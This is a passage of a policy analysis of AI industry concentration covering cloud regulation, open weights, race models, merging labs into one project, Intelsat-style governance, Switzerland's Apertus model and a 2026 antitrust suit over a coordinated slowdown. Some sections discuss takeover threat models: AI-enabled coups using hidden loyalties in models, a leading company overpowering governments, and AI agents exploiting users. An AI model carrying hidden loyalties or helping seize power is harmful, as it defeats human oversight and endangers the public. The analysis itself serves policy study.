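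Companies normally become gatekeepers by passing size thresholds, such as 45 million monthly users in the EU. Cloud companies sell mostly to other businesses, which makes their users hard to count, so the Commission investigated Amazon and Microsoft individually. It found that many businesses depend on the two companies' cloud services and have trouble leaving them. Amazon and Microsoft have six months to comply with the Act and could be fined up to 10% of their worldwide revenue if they don't. They must let customers move their data continuously and switch between software services in the cloud. However, Kirkwood points out that lawmakers wrote few of the Act's other duties with cloud computing in mind. The Commission is still investigating whether the Act suits cloud computing.

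The UK has relied more on voluntary promises. In July 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority's *Cloud services market investigation* recommended investigating whether to give Microsoft and Amazon "strategic market status" in cloud services, which would let the authority (CMA) impose special rules on them. In March 2026 the CMA's board instead accepted non-binding commitments from both companies, according to Tech Policy Press. The law firm Macfarlanes reports that they offered to reduce or remove the fees for taking data elsewhere and to connect their data centers directly with each other's and Google's. The Balanced Economy Project, which campaigns against monopolies, objected that such promises are usually vague and hard to enforce. It noted the CMA's finding that the two companies controlled 70–80% of the UK cloud market.

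The CMA is closer to using its powers on Microsoft's business software. Its *Proposed decision* (2026), published in October, would give Microsoft strategic market status in that area, and a final decision is due by February 13, 2027. Ingham (2026) reports in *Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight under CMA proposal* that the CMA is also looking at how Microsoft bundles its products and at rivals to its AI assistant, Copilot.

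In the United States, FTC staff examined cloud companies' partnerships with AI developers in a 2024 inquiry. They warned that these deals could make it harder for a developer to change cloud provider, and could give the cloud company sensitive information about the developer's technology and business (FTC, 2025). Their report did not require any company to change its practices. More recent FTC action on AI developers has concerned their conduct. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) reported a new inquiry in September, and *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported demands for records the following month.

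At a conference in August 2026, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson called competition among developers of language models "pretty ferocious" and pointed to their almost weekly releases (Casper, 2026, *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream*). He refused to say whether four or five major labs were enough. He said the cost of building a competitive model seemed to be falling, and that this was a good sign however many labs remained.

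Ferguson's answer makes sense for an enforcer, whose job is to stop unlawful mergers and practices, not to choose the number of firms. His evidence is weaker, because the cost of matching last year's best model has fallen but the cost of staying at the frontier has not. If only three companies could afford to stay there, they would still control the newest capabilities, even if cheap, slightly older models were plentiful.

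Ferguson shares Narechania and Sitaraman's worry about suppliers. He fears that monopolies in chips, energy or construction could squeeze AI developers, or that a company could buy control of a chokepoint. But he talks about stopping illegal conduct when it occurs, while they want rules in place beforehand.

### A financial bust and the market for AI agents

A financial bust could concentrate the AI industry faster than ordinary competition would. Wheeler (2026), a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telephone and broadcasting companies, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a crash like past railroad crashes could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

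OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to spend huge sums on computing power and depend on investors' continued confidence, while Google, Amazon and Microsoft can draw on profits from other businesses. If investors stopped funding AI developers, these three would be among the few companies able to buy one that was struggling. A regulator might find such a purchase hard to block, because US merger law makes an exception for a failing firm that has no better buyer.

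A separation rule already in force would keep the cloud companies out of the bidding. But then nobody might buy the developer, and its researchers could still leave for a larger company, as most of Inflection AI's staff did. A government might therefore need to provide money as well as rules to keep the number of developers up after a crash.

AI agents, which can shop, book travel and send messages for their users, could add another form of concentration. *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (Colville, 2026) presents a report on these agents by the Open Markets Institute, an antimonopoly research group. Six companies have released personal agents for consumers since mid-2026, so the market looks competitive at first sight.

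But some of these companies can put their agents in front of people far more easily than others. Colville lists 29 Google products around its Gemini assistant, including Android, Chrome and Gmail, and 18 Microsoft products around Copilot. If one agent handled most of people's shopping, its owner could charge merchants high commissions, recommend whoever paid the most, or use personal data to work out the highest price each customer would accept. The owner could also influence the news people see.

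These products are too new to show whether any of this will happen. Colville argues that the risks are lower if people can easily change agents. How easily they can switch depends less on how many firms train frontier models than on whether Android gives rival agents the same access as Google's, and whether people can take their data with them. An interoperability rule would address both directly.

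### Open-weight models

Open-weight models could spread power without any government action, because a company that downloads one avoids the cost of training its own. In 2023 GitHub, Hugging Face and four other organizations told European lawmakers that open-source development could help newcomers and smaller companies compete. Sitaraman's 2025 essay *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* points to the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose model matched or beat the American giants' models with a fraction of their resources.

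Narechania and Sitaraman nevertheless doubt that open models will break up the oligopoly. Some supposedly open models come with restrictions. The license for Llama 3.1, for example, requires Meta's approval for applications with more than 700 million users, which lets Meta refuse the rivals most able to challenge it. Even a completely free model needs chips to run on, so a startup that builds its product on the Chinese model Kimi still has to buy or rent them, often from the same few suppliers.

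Large companies can also use open products to strengthen their own position. Google lets other companies use its Android operating system for free, yet Android and Apple's iOS are the only real choices for a phone. AI shows signs of the same pattern. Amazon gives away its Ergo model but can earn money by renting out the computers that run it. Nvidia, the buyer of Hugging Face, gains from open models because they need chips.

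Open weights have mixed effects on safety too. They reduce the value of being first if competitors can soon download something almost as good, and in the earlier four-firm example, sharing the prize made the race much safer. But that example assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, and some of those people will remove its safeguards. Open weights therefore look safest for models too weak to do serious harm, which also confer the least power.

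### Would more rivals mean a faster race?

Critics of the antimonopoly programme can accept its account of chips and still say that competition among AI developers is healthy, as Ferguson does. Sitaraman agrees that the market for models is more competitive than the markets for chips and cloud computing. The two sides disagree mainly about whether that competition can last when developers depend on a few suppliers, some of which also compete with them.

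Another objection is that early rules could freeze the industry in its current shape. In a 2025 speech in Paris, US Vice President J.D. Vance argued that excessive regulation keeps new firms out. Narechania and Sitaraman reply that rules on access help new firms get in. Events since 2024 partly support both views. Chips and cloud computing are still concentrated, as Narechania and Sitaraman expected. But OpenAI has reduced its dependence on Microsoft without a separation rule, and Anthropic and SpaceX have joined the ten largest cloud providers. If Congress had separated cloud computing from models in 2024, it might have kept those two out. Rules on switching and equal terms carry less of this risk because they don't restrict which businesses a company may be in.

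The hardest objection comes from the race models, in which more developers usually means more danger. Narechania and Sitaraman don't answer it, since they address the harms of market concentration and leave many other problems with AI aside. Sitaraman's essay doesn't answer it either, and it praises competition for speeding up innovation, which is a source of danger in those models.

Their work suggests a partial reply, which is that customers can leave a careless company if they have somewhere else to go, and regulators can control dangerous uses through the suppliers that everyone depends on. But customers can't judge a small risk of catastrophe. Dispersing the cloud market would also make it harder to control AI through its suppliers, because there would be more of them.

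Separating layers avoids the objection better than adding developers does. Splitting Google's cloud business from its AI lab wouldn't change the number of frontier developers. It might also make winning less valuable, because the winner couldn't use its models to take over cloud computing as well. Gan's formula gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. In that model, a higher hurdle means a faster race:

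| Frontier developers | Prize for winning, relative to the value of surviving without it | Hurdle (% a month) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 times | 8.3 |
| 4 | 3 times | 10.6 |
| 3 | Equal | 4.5 |
| 4 | Equal | 5.5 |

Suppose separation reduced the prize but also made it easier for a fourth developer to enter. The race would still be slower than before if the prize fell by more than about 37%.

Separation probably would not reduce the prize that much. An AI system that could do most cognitive work would be worth a fortune even if its owner had no cloud business. Separation could also bring trailing developers closer to the leader by giving them equal access to chips, and in the 2013 race model the danger was greatest when the top two teams were close. Requiring competitors to share what their models learn would reduce a leader's advantage more directly, though only for the kinds of improvement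 the rule covered.

A public cloud large enough to support new frontier developers would be open to the objection that it pays for more firms to join the race. The government could make safety testing a condition of using the cloud, but that condition would not apply to developers that rented their chips elsewhere.

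## Government as developer: a single project or a public competitor

A government that doubts it can control private developers could build AI itself. One proposal is to merge the leading labs into a single national or international project, the most extreme form of consolidation. The other is to add a competitor by funding a cautious public developer alongside the private firms.

### One Western project

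*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note from Forethought, a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, examines the case for merging projects. It compares one project with several on racing, theft and the concentration of power.

Merging looks very attractive in the race models. In Gan's baseline, the risk of catastrophe falls from 53% with two firms to 6% with one. Forethought expects a smaller benefit, because teams inside one project could still race each other and regulation might slow separate labs without merging them. Merging would also end some useful rivalry, since labs have reason to scrutinize each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look more responsible than their competitors.

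A Western merger also leaves China in the race. Gan's model has no foreign developers, but if China counts as one more firm of equal size, merging three American labs turns a four-way race into a two-way race. In Gan's baseline, that lowers the risk from 81% to 53%, which is a large reduction but still far above 6%.

Supporters reply that pooling the West's chips would give it a bigger lead over China, and that it could use this lead to slow down later. The five largest American developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 3.5 times as much as OpenAI alone. But OpenAI's computing power had grown 17-fold in two years, and at that pace it would grow 3.5-fold in about 11 months. Pooling all this computing power would therefore give a one-time gain equal to a little under a year of growth.

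Forethought lists several things that could reduce that lead. A merged project would probably be more bureaucratic and might innovate less. China might merge its own labs, perhaps more efficiently, or try to slow the United States down by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. The lead also makes AI safer only if the government is willing to use it to stop and do safety work, which would be hard if it had justified the merger as a way to beat China.

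A single project would give thieves fewer places to break into. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of five labs has a 10% chance per year of losing its model weights, which are all a thief needs to run the model. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one lab loses its weights in a given year is 41%. A single project could attract much more serious attacks, with a 30% chance of success, and still be safer. But if only the leading lab's model is worth stealing, merging raises the risk that matters from 10% to 30%. The top labs are only months apart, so the second-best model is probably worth stealing too, which favors the merger.

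Forethought thinks a single project would do more to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which has the most resources and would have an even stronger motive to steal from it. Forethought also sees no reason in principle why the US government couldn't provide strong security for several labs, or require it of them.

The note argues against merging labs into a single project because doing so would concentrate power. Competing labs have to sell good models to the public to survive, while a single project could keep its best models to itself. It would also be closer to the government, because the president could give one project more attention than each of several. Careful design could help, for instance by letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them. But the project would then be selling its models because of a policy it could change, rather than because the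 market forced it to.

Forethought's note concludes that nobody should be confident either way, but its best guess is that a single project is "probably net bad". That guess depends on Forethought's estimate that the chance of doom from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, is under 10%. Forethought acknowledges that it hasn't modeled the trade-off between this risk and concentrated power. Someone who put the chance of doom at 50% could accept nearly everything else in the note and still want a single project.

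Forethought disagrees with some advocates of planning for a single project, who think rising training costs will lead to one anyway. It argues that there is room for a second project if AGI brings in more than twice what it costs to train, and that a government can be deeply involved through contracts without owning anything. Forethought gives more weight to how well either arrangement is run than to the number of projects. It suggests, among other options, a central project that does only the basic training and safety testing, then shares models close to its best with private companies. Another option is to keep several labs but require each to get a central body's approval before training a much more capable model, which would be a common rule rather than a merger.

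### How Intelsat divided ownership and votes

Governments have deliberately created a single supplier of an important technology before. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States and its allies set up one organization in 1964 to own and run the world's communications satellites.

The United States could have built a satellite communications network alone, or left the job to AT&T, which carried almost all international calls from the country and wanted to build its own network. But Washington expected AT&T to focus on the busy routes between rich countries, while the government also wanted to reach developing countries before they turned communist. So in 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company with a public mandate. Telephone carriers and the general public each got half of the shares. Six of its 15 directors represented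 the carriers, six represented the public shareholders, and the president appointed three.

COMSAT managed the system for Intelsat, whose members put in capital, paid for the service they used and received a return on their investment. They also got free access to the inventions and technical data. Votes depended on how much each country was expected to use the system, estimated from its international telephone traffic:

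| Members in 1964 | Share of votes |
|---|---|
| United States | 60.1% |
| European countries | about 31.4% |
| Canada, Japan and Australia together | 8.5% |

Nothing could pass without the United States, but on 14 kinds of important decisions it also needed another 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Japan and Australia could supply only 8.5%, so it had to win over some Europeans. If the members still disagreed after 60 days, the requirement fell to 8.5% for budgets, contracts, launches and the satellites themselves. The Europeans could therefore delay those decisions but not block them. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

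The agreement also protected the American veto as countries joined. New members could hold at most 17% of the votes between them, and the founders' shares would shrink in proportion, with a floor of 50.5% for the United States. (The published figures don't quite fit, since 83% of 60.1% is 49.9%. A starting share of 61% would give 50.6%, so the 60.1% may be a slip.)

Intelsat took two years to negotiate. It launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every inhabited continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. It moved this fast partly because the Europeans accepted American control on the condition that everyone would renegotiate later. The new agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40%, moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat by 1979, and gave members a procedure for setting up separate systems. Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international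 satellites for over a decade. It then lost much of its business to regional satellites and fiber-optic cables, and its members privatized it in 2001.

Intelsat had a monopoly only on owning and running the satellites, and outside companies competed to build them. An AI project with the same structure could own the frontier models and hire several labs to develop them. That would keep some technical expertise outside the project, although a lab whose only customer was the project would be reluctant to criticize it.

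Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* draws on this history to propose a project founded by a small group of democracies. They would ban frontier training outside the project, and the United States would hold 52% of the votes. The paper argues that most of the gains come from two features: a monopoly on developing AGI, and some way to stop the leading country from sliding into dictatorship. The United States could win any ordinary vote alone, so its allies' protection would depend on which decisions needed a larger majority. According to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), the group doesn't plan to pursue most of this work further.

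The comparison with satellites seems weakest on what happens if things go wrong. Countries that disliked Intelsat could eventually use cables or their own satellites, and armed forces had separate systems. A project with a legal monopoly on AGI would deliberately remove those alternatives. A promise to renegotiate would also be worth less. In 1964 everyone expected the American lead to shrink, so the Europeans could count on having more bargaining power later, but the lead of a country that controls AGI might grow.

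The allies have leverage now that they lacked in 1964. The United States didn't need their technology to build satellites, but frontier AI depends on TSMC's factories in Taiwan and ASML's machines from the Netherlands. Forethought expects this to get the allies better terms but make negotiations slower. It would also give them a way to enforce those terms, at least until the project had all the chips it needed.

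### Who could stop a single project

When every leading lab belongs to one project, nobody outside has both the skill to spot misconduct and a commercial reason to expose it. This matters because a president who wants to ignore an election needs soldiers and officials to go along, and some may refuse. AI could remove that obstacle. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) identifies three things that would make such a coup easier: AI workers loyal only to an institution's leaders, loyalties hidden in a model where outsiders can't find them, and exclusive access to the most powerful systems. A single project makes exclusive access normal and leaves fewer experts to find hidden loyalties.

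Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, worries that a private company, rather than a government, could pull far enough ahead in AI to stage a coup. The top few companies have stayed within months of each other, but a lead of a few months could matter much more once AI does most AI research. A three-month lead is a 19% advantage if models double in capability every year, but an eightfold advantage if they double every month. The police and the army might then depend on the leading company's AI to protect them from that same AI. The company could also keep its best system to itself and use it to design weapons.

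One could try to prevent this by keeping several companies level with each other. Cotra points out that this would keep the race close, which conflicts with safety, and doubts that anyone could engineer a tie that precisely. If that's right, the rivals that a merger would remove may not have been much of a check, because they can restrain the leader only while they are close behind it.

Cotra's own remedies are rules about conduct. Companies would have to sell any model they use internally and train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with controls to stop a chief executive from secretly changing that training. A third party would check that they complied. The first rule would sometimes make dangerous abilities available to buy, as would any duty to serve all customers. Both rules could also apply to a government project, but the third party would then need to be independent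 of both the government and the lab.

A post in Forethought's newsletter, titled *Paths to extreme power concentration* on the forum LessWrong (nonplus, 2026), estimates whether trouble is more likely to come from the company or the government. It gives a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arrives this century and that developers solve alignment, so AI systems reliably do what the people in charge of them intend. Someone who saw a 50% chance of both conditions being met would count this as about 11.5 percentage points of overall risk, before adding any risk from worlds where either is not met.

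Most of the 23% involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and an elected leader who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only company leaders total about 8%. That share is low mainly because a company has to overcome its own government, which can foresee the danger and has the means to act.

These figures are one author's judgements, with wide ranges. They come from a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates, so they can't be more reliable than those guesses. The reasoning about routes is more useful than the totals, because a reader can accept it without believing the 23%.

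That reasoning counts against merging the labs under a government. A merger would eliminate the company routes, since no independent company would be left to seize power. But it would also give an elected leader control of the leading lab, which is half of the second large route, and it would end the standoff between company and government that keeps the company routes down to 8%.

Routes through heads of government must account for between 11.5 and 15 of the 23 points. By a rough calculation, a merger that eliminated all 8 points of company risk would still raise the total if it made the government routes more than about 53–70% likelier. Merging every lab under one president could easily do that. The main counterargument is that a merger might also help the democracies stay ahead of an autocracy, since an autocracy taking the lead is the other large route, but Forethought couldn't tell whether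 it would.

A government might also end up with a single project without choosing one. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes an unlikely but extreme scenario in which governments exempt AI companies from ordinary rules to win a race with other countries. The companies then buy up much of the economy, and governments absorb them into the security state as public-private partnerships that could cut off a firm or a whole country by refusing it access to AI. Carvalho regards competition policy as a critical tool for preventing this, which is hard to reconcile with deliberately merging developers into one project.

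Making the project international would partly address the risk that a president misuses it, because the president would need foreign governments to cooperate or at least not to notice. Giving allies votes wouldn't be enough. If all the data centers were in Nevada, the American government could ignore the other members and seize the facilities, so the allies would also need to hold some of the chips or share control of the model weights.

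### Switzerland's public model

A public developer working alongside private ones avoids this problem because its rivals stay in business. In the race model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a government project that puts safety before speed can also make private firms more careful. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety, new study finds*, Switzerland is now pursuing a similar approach.

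The Swiss project is called Apertus, Latin for "open". Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) and released it in September 2025. It has two versions, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The team trained both on 15 trillion tokens (pieces of words) from 1,811 languages, using up to 4,096 GPUs at once (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, *Apertus*, 2025).

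Its builders published the weights, the code, the intermediate versions and the means to reconstruct the training data. They used only openly available text and left out websites whose owners had asked AI companies to stay away, even if the text had been collected before the owner objected. They also changed the training method so the model rarely repeats its training text word for word.

The project is tiny by frontier standards. Even if each of the project's GPUs counts as a full H100, OpenAI was using about 425 times as many at the end of 2025. *Compliant by design*, from the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW), puts the cost of electricity for training at over a million Swiss francs and describes Switzerland as lucky to have bought its chips before the United States restricted their export. For the next round, the team has 20 million francs ($25 million) of federal money and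 the use of the national supercomputer, according to Swissinfo's *Fact and fiction about the Swiss AI model Apertus*. OpenAI's computing budget for 2026 is about $50 billion, and at that rate it would spend $25 million in under four and a half hours.

An engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses Apertus a lot and likes it for translation, estimated that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it came out, according to Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*. In the Apertus team's own tests, the 70-billion-parameter version scored well below open-weight models of similar size in programming, mathematics and reasoning. Martin Jaggi, one of the project's leaders, said in an interview with the software company ti&m that fully open models trail open-weight ones by a few months, and that those trail the commercial frontier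 by a few more. That is a smaller gap, but it describes the best fully open models in general, and Apertus's test results fit the two-year estimate better.

The team released version 1.5 on July 24, 2026. It was made by training the larger of the old models on another 2 trillion tokens and the smaller on another 4 trillion, according to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026). The models can now take in images and, experimentally, speech. They can also reason before they answer and handle four times as much text at once. The team wants to make two releases a year. Jaggi had promised a completely new model in late 2026, but the official plan now puts Apertus 2.0 in 2027.

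By September 2026, people had downloaded Apertus over four million times, though Swissinfo notes that downloads are a poor guide to use, and its developers knew of at least 70 outside deployments. The canton of Ticino translates sensitive documents with it, and a newsroom in Basel searches years of parliamentary transcripts. *Apertus partners with Proton's Lumo AI assistant* (Anchisi, 2026) reports that the Swiss company Proton added Apertus 1.5 to its assistant, Lumo, that same month, which gave the researchers their first direct feedback from everyday use. The Zurich agency Liip tested Apertus but hasn't yet used it for clients, partly because its answers stray too far from their sources.

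### Can a developer two years behind change the race?

In the race model, a public developer lowers the risk mainly because it might win. The Swiss aren't trying to win with Apertus, and nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic is worried that they will. "Apertus is not about competing with frontier models from private companies," Imanol Schlag, another of its leaders, said in the announcement from CSCS (2026).

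A developer that trails the frontier could still reduce the profits that leading developers compete for by giving customers an alternative, but open-weight models already do this better for most customers. The best open-weight models trail the frontier by only months, so a company that wants a free model and doesn't care how it was trained has little reason to choose one that is two years behind. Apertus competes for customers who do care, such as migration offices and hospitals. They are worth serving, but winning business such as Ticino's translation work would do little to reduce the profits that OpenAI's investors expect.

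The open research doesn't slow the leaders either, because in Gan's model they slow down only if every firm publishes at once. When only the last-place firm publishes, the leaders keep their advantage and can use any helpful findings.

Apertus may influence what governments feel able to demand of AI developers. When developers say that they can't respect opt-outs or disclose their training data, a regulator can now point to a working model whose builders did both. Developers can respond that Apertus scores lower than its rivals on tests. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which built on Apertus because of its openness, told Swissinfo that doing without some data reduces performance. Apertus shows that the rules are feasible, but nobody can tell how much of the performance gap comes from the data, because Apertus also had far less computing power than its rivals.

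A government that wants to inspect frontier developers, or to check a single merged project, needs people who have worked on training large models and don't work for the firms they inspect. Few students anywhere get that experience, but students at ETH Zurich and EPFL can, so Switzerland is getting some of these people for very little money.

A public developer would need to be close behind the leaders to change their incentives directly. Even a tenth of OpenAI's computing budget would be $5 billion a year, or 200 times the Swiss grant, and a government that spent that much would expect results. Its minister would have to explain each year why the national model was behind, and the developer could catch up most easily by putting more of its computing power into speed. The benefit in the race model depends on the public developer staying cautious while it loses, because without that caution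 it would be just another firm in the race, though a government-funded one.

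## Letting rivals agree to slow down: the 2026 antitrust dispute

A government that wants to slow AI development could leave every developer independent and let them agree on a common pace. In the United States this would probably require an antitrust exemption, which lets competitors make agreements that competition law would otherwise forbid. AI companies asked for one in 2026. Within a week of the most public request, the chairman of the FTC said that everyone should be suspicious of it, and four of the companies' customers sued.

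### From a conditional offer to a lawsuit

The dispute grew out of an essay by the Anthropic Institute on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without human help. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes the essay's central offer, in which Anthropic said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

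A pause would require several well-funded labs in more than one country to stop on the same terms, and each would have to check that the others had really stopped. They would also need to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic saw little use in pausing alone, because that would only change which company was in front.

Experience supports that last point. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, called for a six-month pause on large training runs. Tens of thousands of people signed the call, but no lab paused. A six-month pause would also have a larger effect now. Felstead cites METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete alone doubles about every four months. At that rate, it would grow 2.8-fold in six months without a pause.

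On July 28, 2026, senior staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and called on the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

Amodei went further on September 12 in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed that the leading labs coordinate limits on the rate of progress. He warned that AI agents might be able to shut down the internet in as little as six months. To address the legal problem, he wrote, the government would have to issue a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety, though it would not have to join the labs' discussions.

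*Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) recounts the replies to Amodei's essay in the same way the plaintiffs later did. Within about an hour, Musk wrote "Dario is right". Altman sided with Amodei and said OpenAI would take the plan's first step, and Hassabis also endorsed the essay. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

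On September 18, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. In the case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, they accuse the four companies of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. The plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on agreements between companies, prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. They must decide whether there was an agreement and, if so, whether it restrained trade unreasonably.

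A company that decides on its own to slow down has not made an agreement with its rivals, even if they do the same a week later. In 2007 the Supreme Court threw out a suit against telephone companies because the plaintiffs alleged that the companies had acted alike but gave too few facts to suggest that they had agreed to.

If there was an agreement, a court usually judges it under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition. The defendant can then point to a benefit for competition, such as a better product, and the plaintiff can answer that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit. This process can take years and require a lot of expert testimony.

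Courts skip the inquiry for a few kinds of agreement and treat them as illegal per se, meaning illegal whatever the reason for them. Price-fixing is the best known. Agreements to limit output are another, because they have much the same effect. If the four bakeries in a town agree to bake fewer loaves, the price of bread goes up even if they never discuss prices.

A coordinated pause looks a lot like the bakers' agreement, because competitors would promise each other to stop developing and releasing products for a time. Felstead expects that a court that saw this as an output restriction would condemn it per se. The companies then couldn't defend the pause by arguing that its benefits justified it.

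The companies would have some room to contest the label. Felstead takes the usual rule on output limits from a 1984 Supreme Court case about televised college football, but the Court applied the rule of reason in that case because a sports league can't exist unless its members agree on some things. AI labs could argue that they, too, need some cooperation to sell a product the public can trust. But they can sell models without a pause, and the college sports association that had limited the broadcasts lost even under the rule of reason.

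Much would also depend on what the labs agreed to. Agreeing not to release a model until outsiders have tested whether it helps people make biological weapons resembles an ordinary safety standard, while agreeing not to train a larger model for six months is much closer to competitors limiting output.

### Why safety is a weak defense

Even under the rule of reason, a court might refuse to count safety as a benefit because of *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, a 1978 Supreme Court case. The society's code of ethics barred engineers from competing on price. The society defended the ban by arguing that price competition would lead to poor engineering and endanger the public. As Felstead notes, the Court rejected this defense as a "frontal assault" on the Sherman Act's basic policy.

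The Court reasoned that Congress had already decided in favor of competition. A defendant may argue that an agreement helps competition, but not that competition is a bad idea in its industry. The case for a coordinated pause comes very close to that second argument, because in the race models competition itself leads each developer to take risks that all of them would rather avoid.

Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls mostly on people who are not party to any sale. The second reason seems weak, since most people who cross a bridge never hired the engineer either, and that did not persuade the Court. The scale of the harm is a real difference, but a judge would have to accept a contested forecast before giving it any weight.

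A company's lawyers may also advise against signing even if they don't expect it to lose in court. The company could face years of litigation, damages of three times the loss, further class actions, and suits from state attorneys general, who aren't bound by the federal government's position. Those risks could stop an agreement that a court would eventually have allowed.

### Three ways to arrange a pause

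The most detailed pause plan that Felstead considers comes from the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under their plan, evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it. The other developers learn of the failure and stop work on similar models while someone investigates the danger and finds a way to reduce it. Work resumes when the models meet safety thresholds set in advance.

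Labs could commit themselves to this plan in different ways, and the legal risk rises with the commitment:

| Arrangement | What each lab promises | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Nothing; it decides for itself under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Shared auditor | To pause when an auditor's tests require it, by separate contract with the auditor | Moderate; easier to defend, but still restrains rivals together |
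| Formal agreement | To its rivals directly, that it will stop when they do | High; a court may find it illegal per se |

The auditor helps because no lab has a contract with another. But if OpenAI's model fails a test and Google then has to stop work on a similar one, OpenAI's result has restricted Google's output. Courts can find an agreement among rivals even when their contracts are separate. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that Apple had organized a conspiracy among book publishers, even though each publisher had signed its own contract with Apple.

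An auditor could reduce the risk by stopping only the lab whose model failed, but that would also remove much of the benefit. A competitor a month from the same capability could carry on, and the leading lab would lose its place because it was tested first.

A pause works better when labs commit to it, tell each other about failures, allow inspections and face a penalty for cheating. Felstead points out that these features would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are. A vague understanding would be harder to prove in court, but also easier for a lab to break.

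Labs may have a narrow way to slow down together without breaking antitrust law. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can sustain restraint without signing anything, and American law doesn't forbid companies from watching each other and reacting. Outside evaluators who publish their findings could supply some of the monitoring this needs, with less legal risk than a private exchange between labs. But when executives say publicly that they will slow down if others do, plaintiffs can cite those statements as evidence of an agreement.

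### What the subscribers have to prove

Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs' factual evidence in *Buist* consists entirely of named executives' public statements and press reports, with no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", with Amodei's essay as the offer, the replies as the acceptance and Lehane's remark as the confirmation.

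They also use the request for a waiver against the companies. They argue that Anthropic's request showed it understood that this was coordination between competitors, and that OpenAI showed intent by going ahead without a waiver. Stan calls this sequence the spine of the case. The argument puts companies in an awkward position because it treats asking whether a plan is legal as evidence that the plan is illegal.

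The request itself is lawful, because companies may jointly lobby for almost any law. The Supreme Court settled that in 1961, in a case about railroads that had campaigned for laws against truckers. The plaintiffs object to what they call the "shortcut" of private collective restraint. They accept that companies may seek regulation or an exemption, and they don't object to a company slowing down by its own choice. They also don't claim that the safety concerns are fake.

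Whether the companies made an agreement is less clear than the plaintiffs suggest. Musk's "Dario is right" could mean that he accepted an offer or only that he held the same opinion. None of the public statements that Levine, Stan and Huamani quote gives a rate of progress, a date or a limit on training, so it is hard to say what the companies would have to do to keep their word. Lehane's remark about several weeks of joint work is stronger evidence, but three companies could spend those weeks comparing safety tests without discussing speed. The case against SpaceXAI looks the weakest, because neither the July statement nor Lehane's remark involved it.

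The defendants' best defense is probably that none of them is bound to do anything. It may succeed, but they would have to tell a court that each of them is free to abandon the slowdown they announced to the public.

The plaintiffs must also show that they suffered a loss. Customers in a price-fixing case normally point to a price increase, but here the subscription price has not changed. The plaintiffs instead claim a "quality-adjusted overcharge", arguing that they pay the same price for a product that has improved less than it would have under competition.

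Suppose, with invented numbers, that a subscriber pays $20 a month. Under competition the model would be worth $25 a month to them by next summer, but the agreement holds it to $22. The subscriber gets 88% of the $25 value, so the overcharge is 12% of $20, or $2.40 a month. For ten million subscribers that comes to $288 million a year, which the law would triple to $864 million.

The $25 would be very hard to establish, because nobody can observe a model that was never built. The plaintiffs concede that the alleged agreement is too recent to have affected any product on sale, but they argue that it has already changed how the companies decide what to invest in and when to release it. Their request for an injunction may matter more to the race, because an injunction would forbid the coordination itself.

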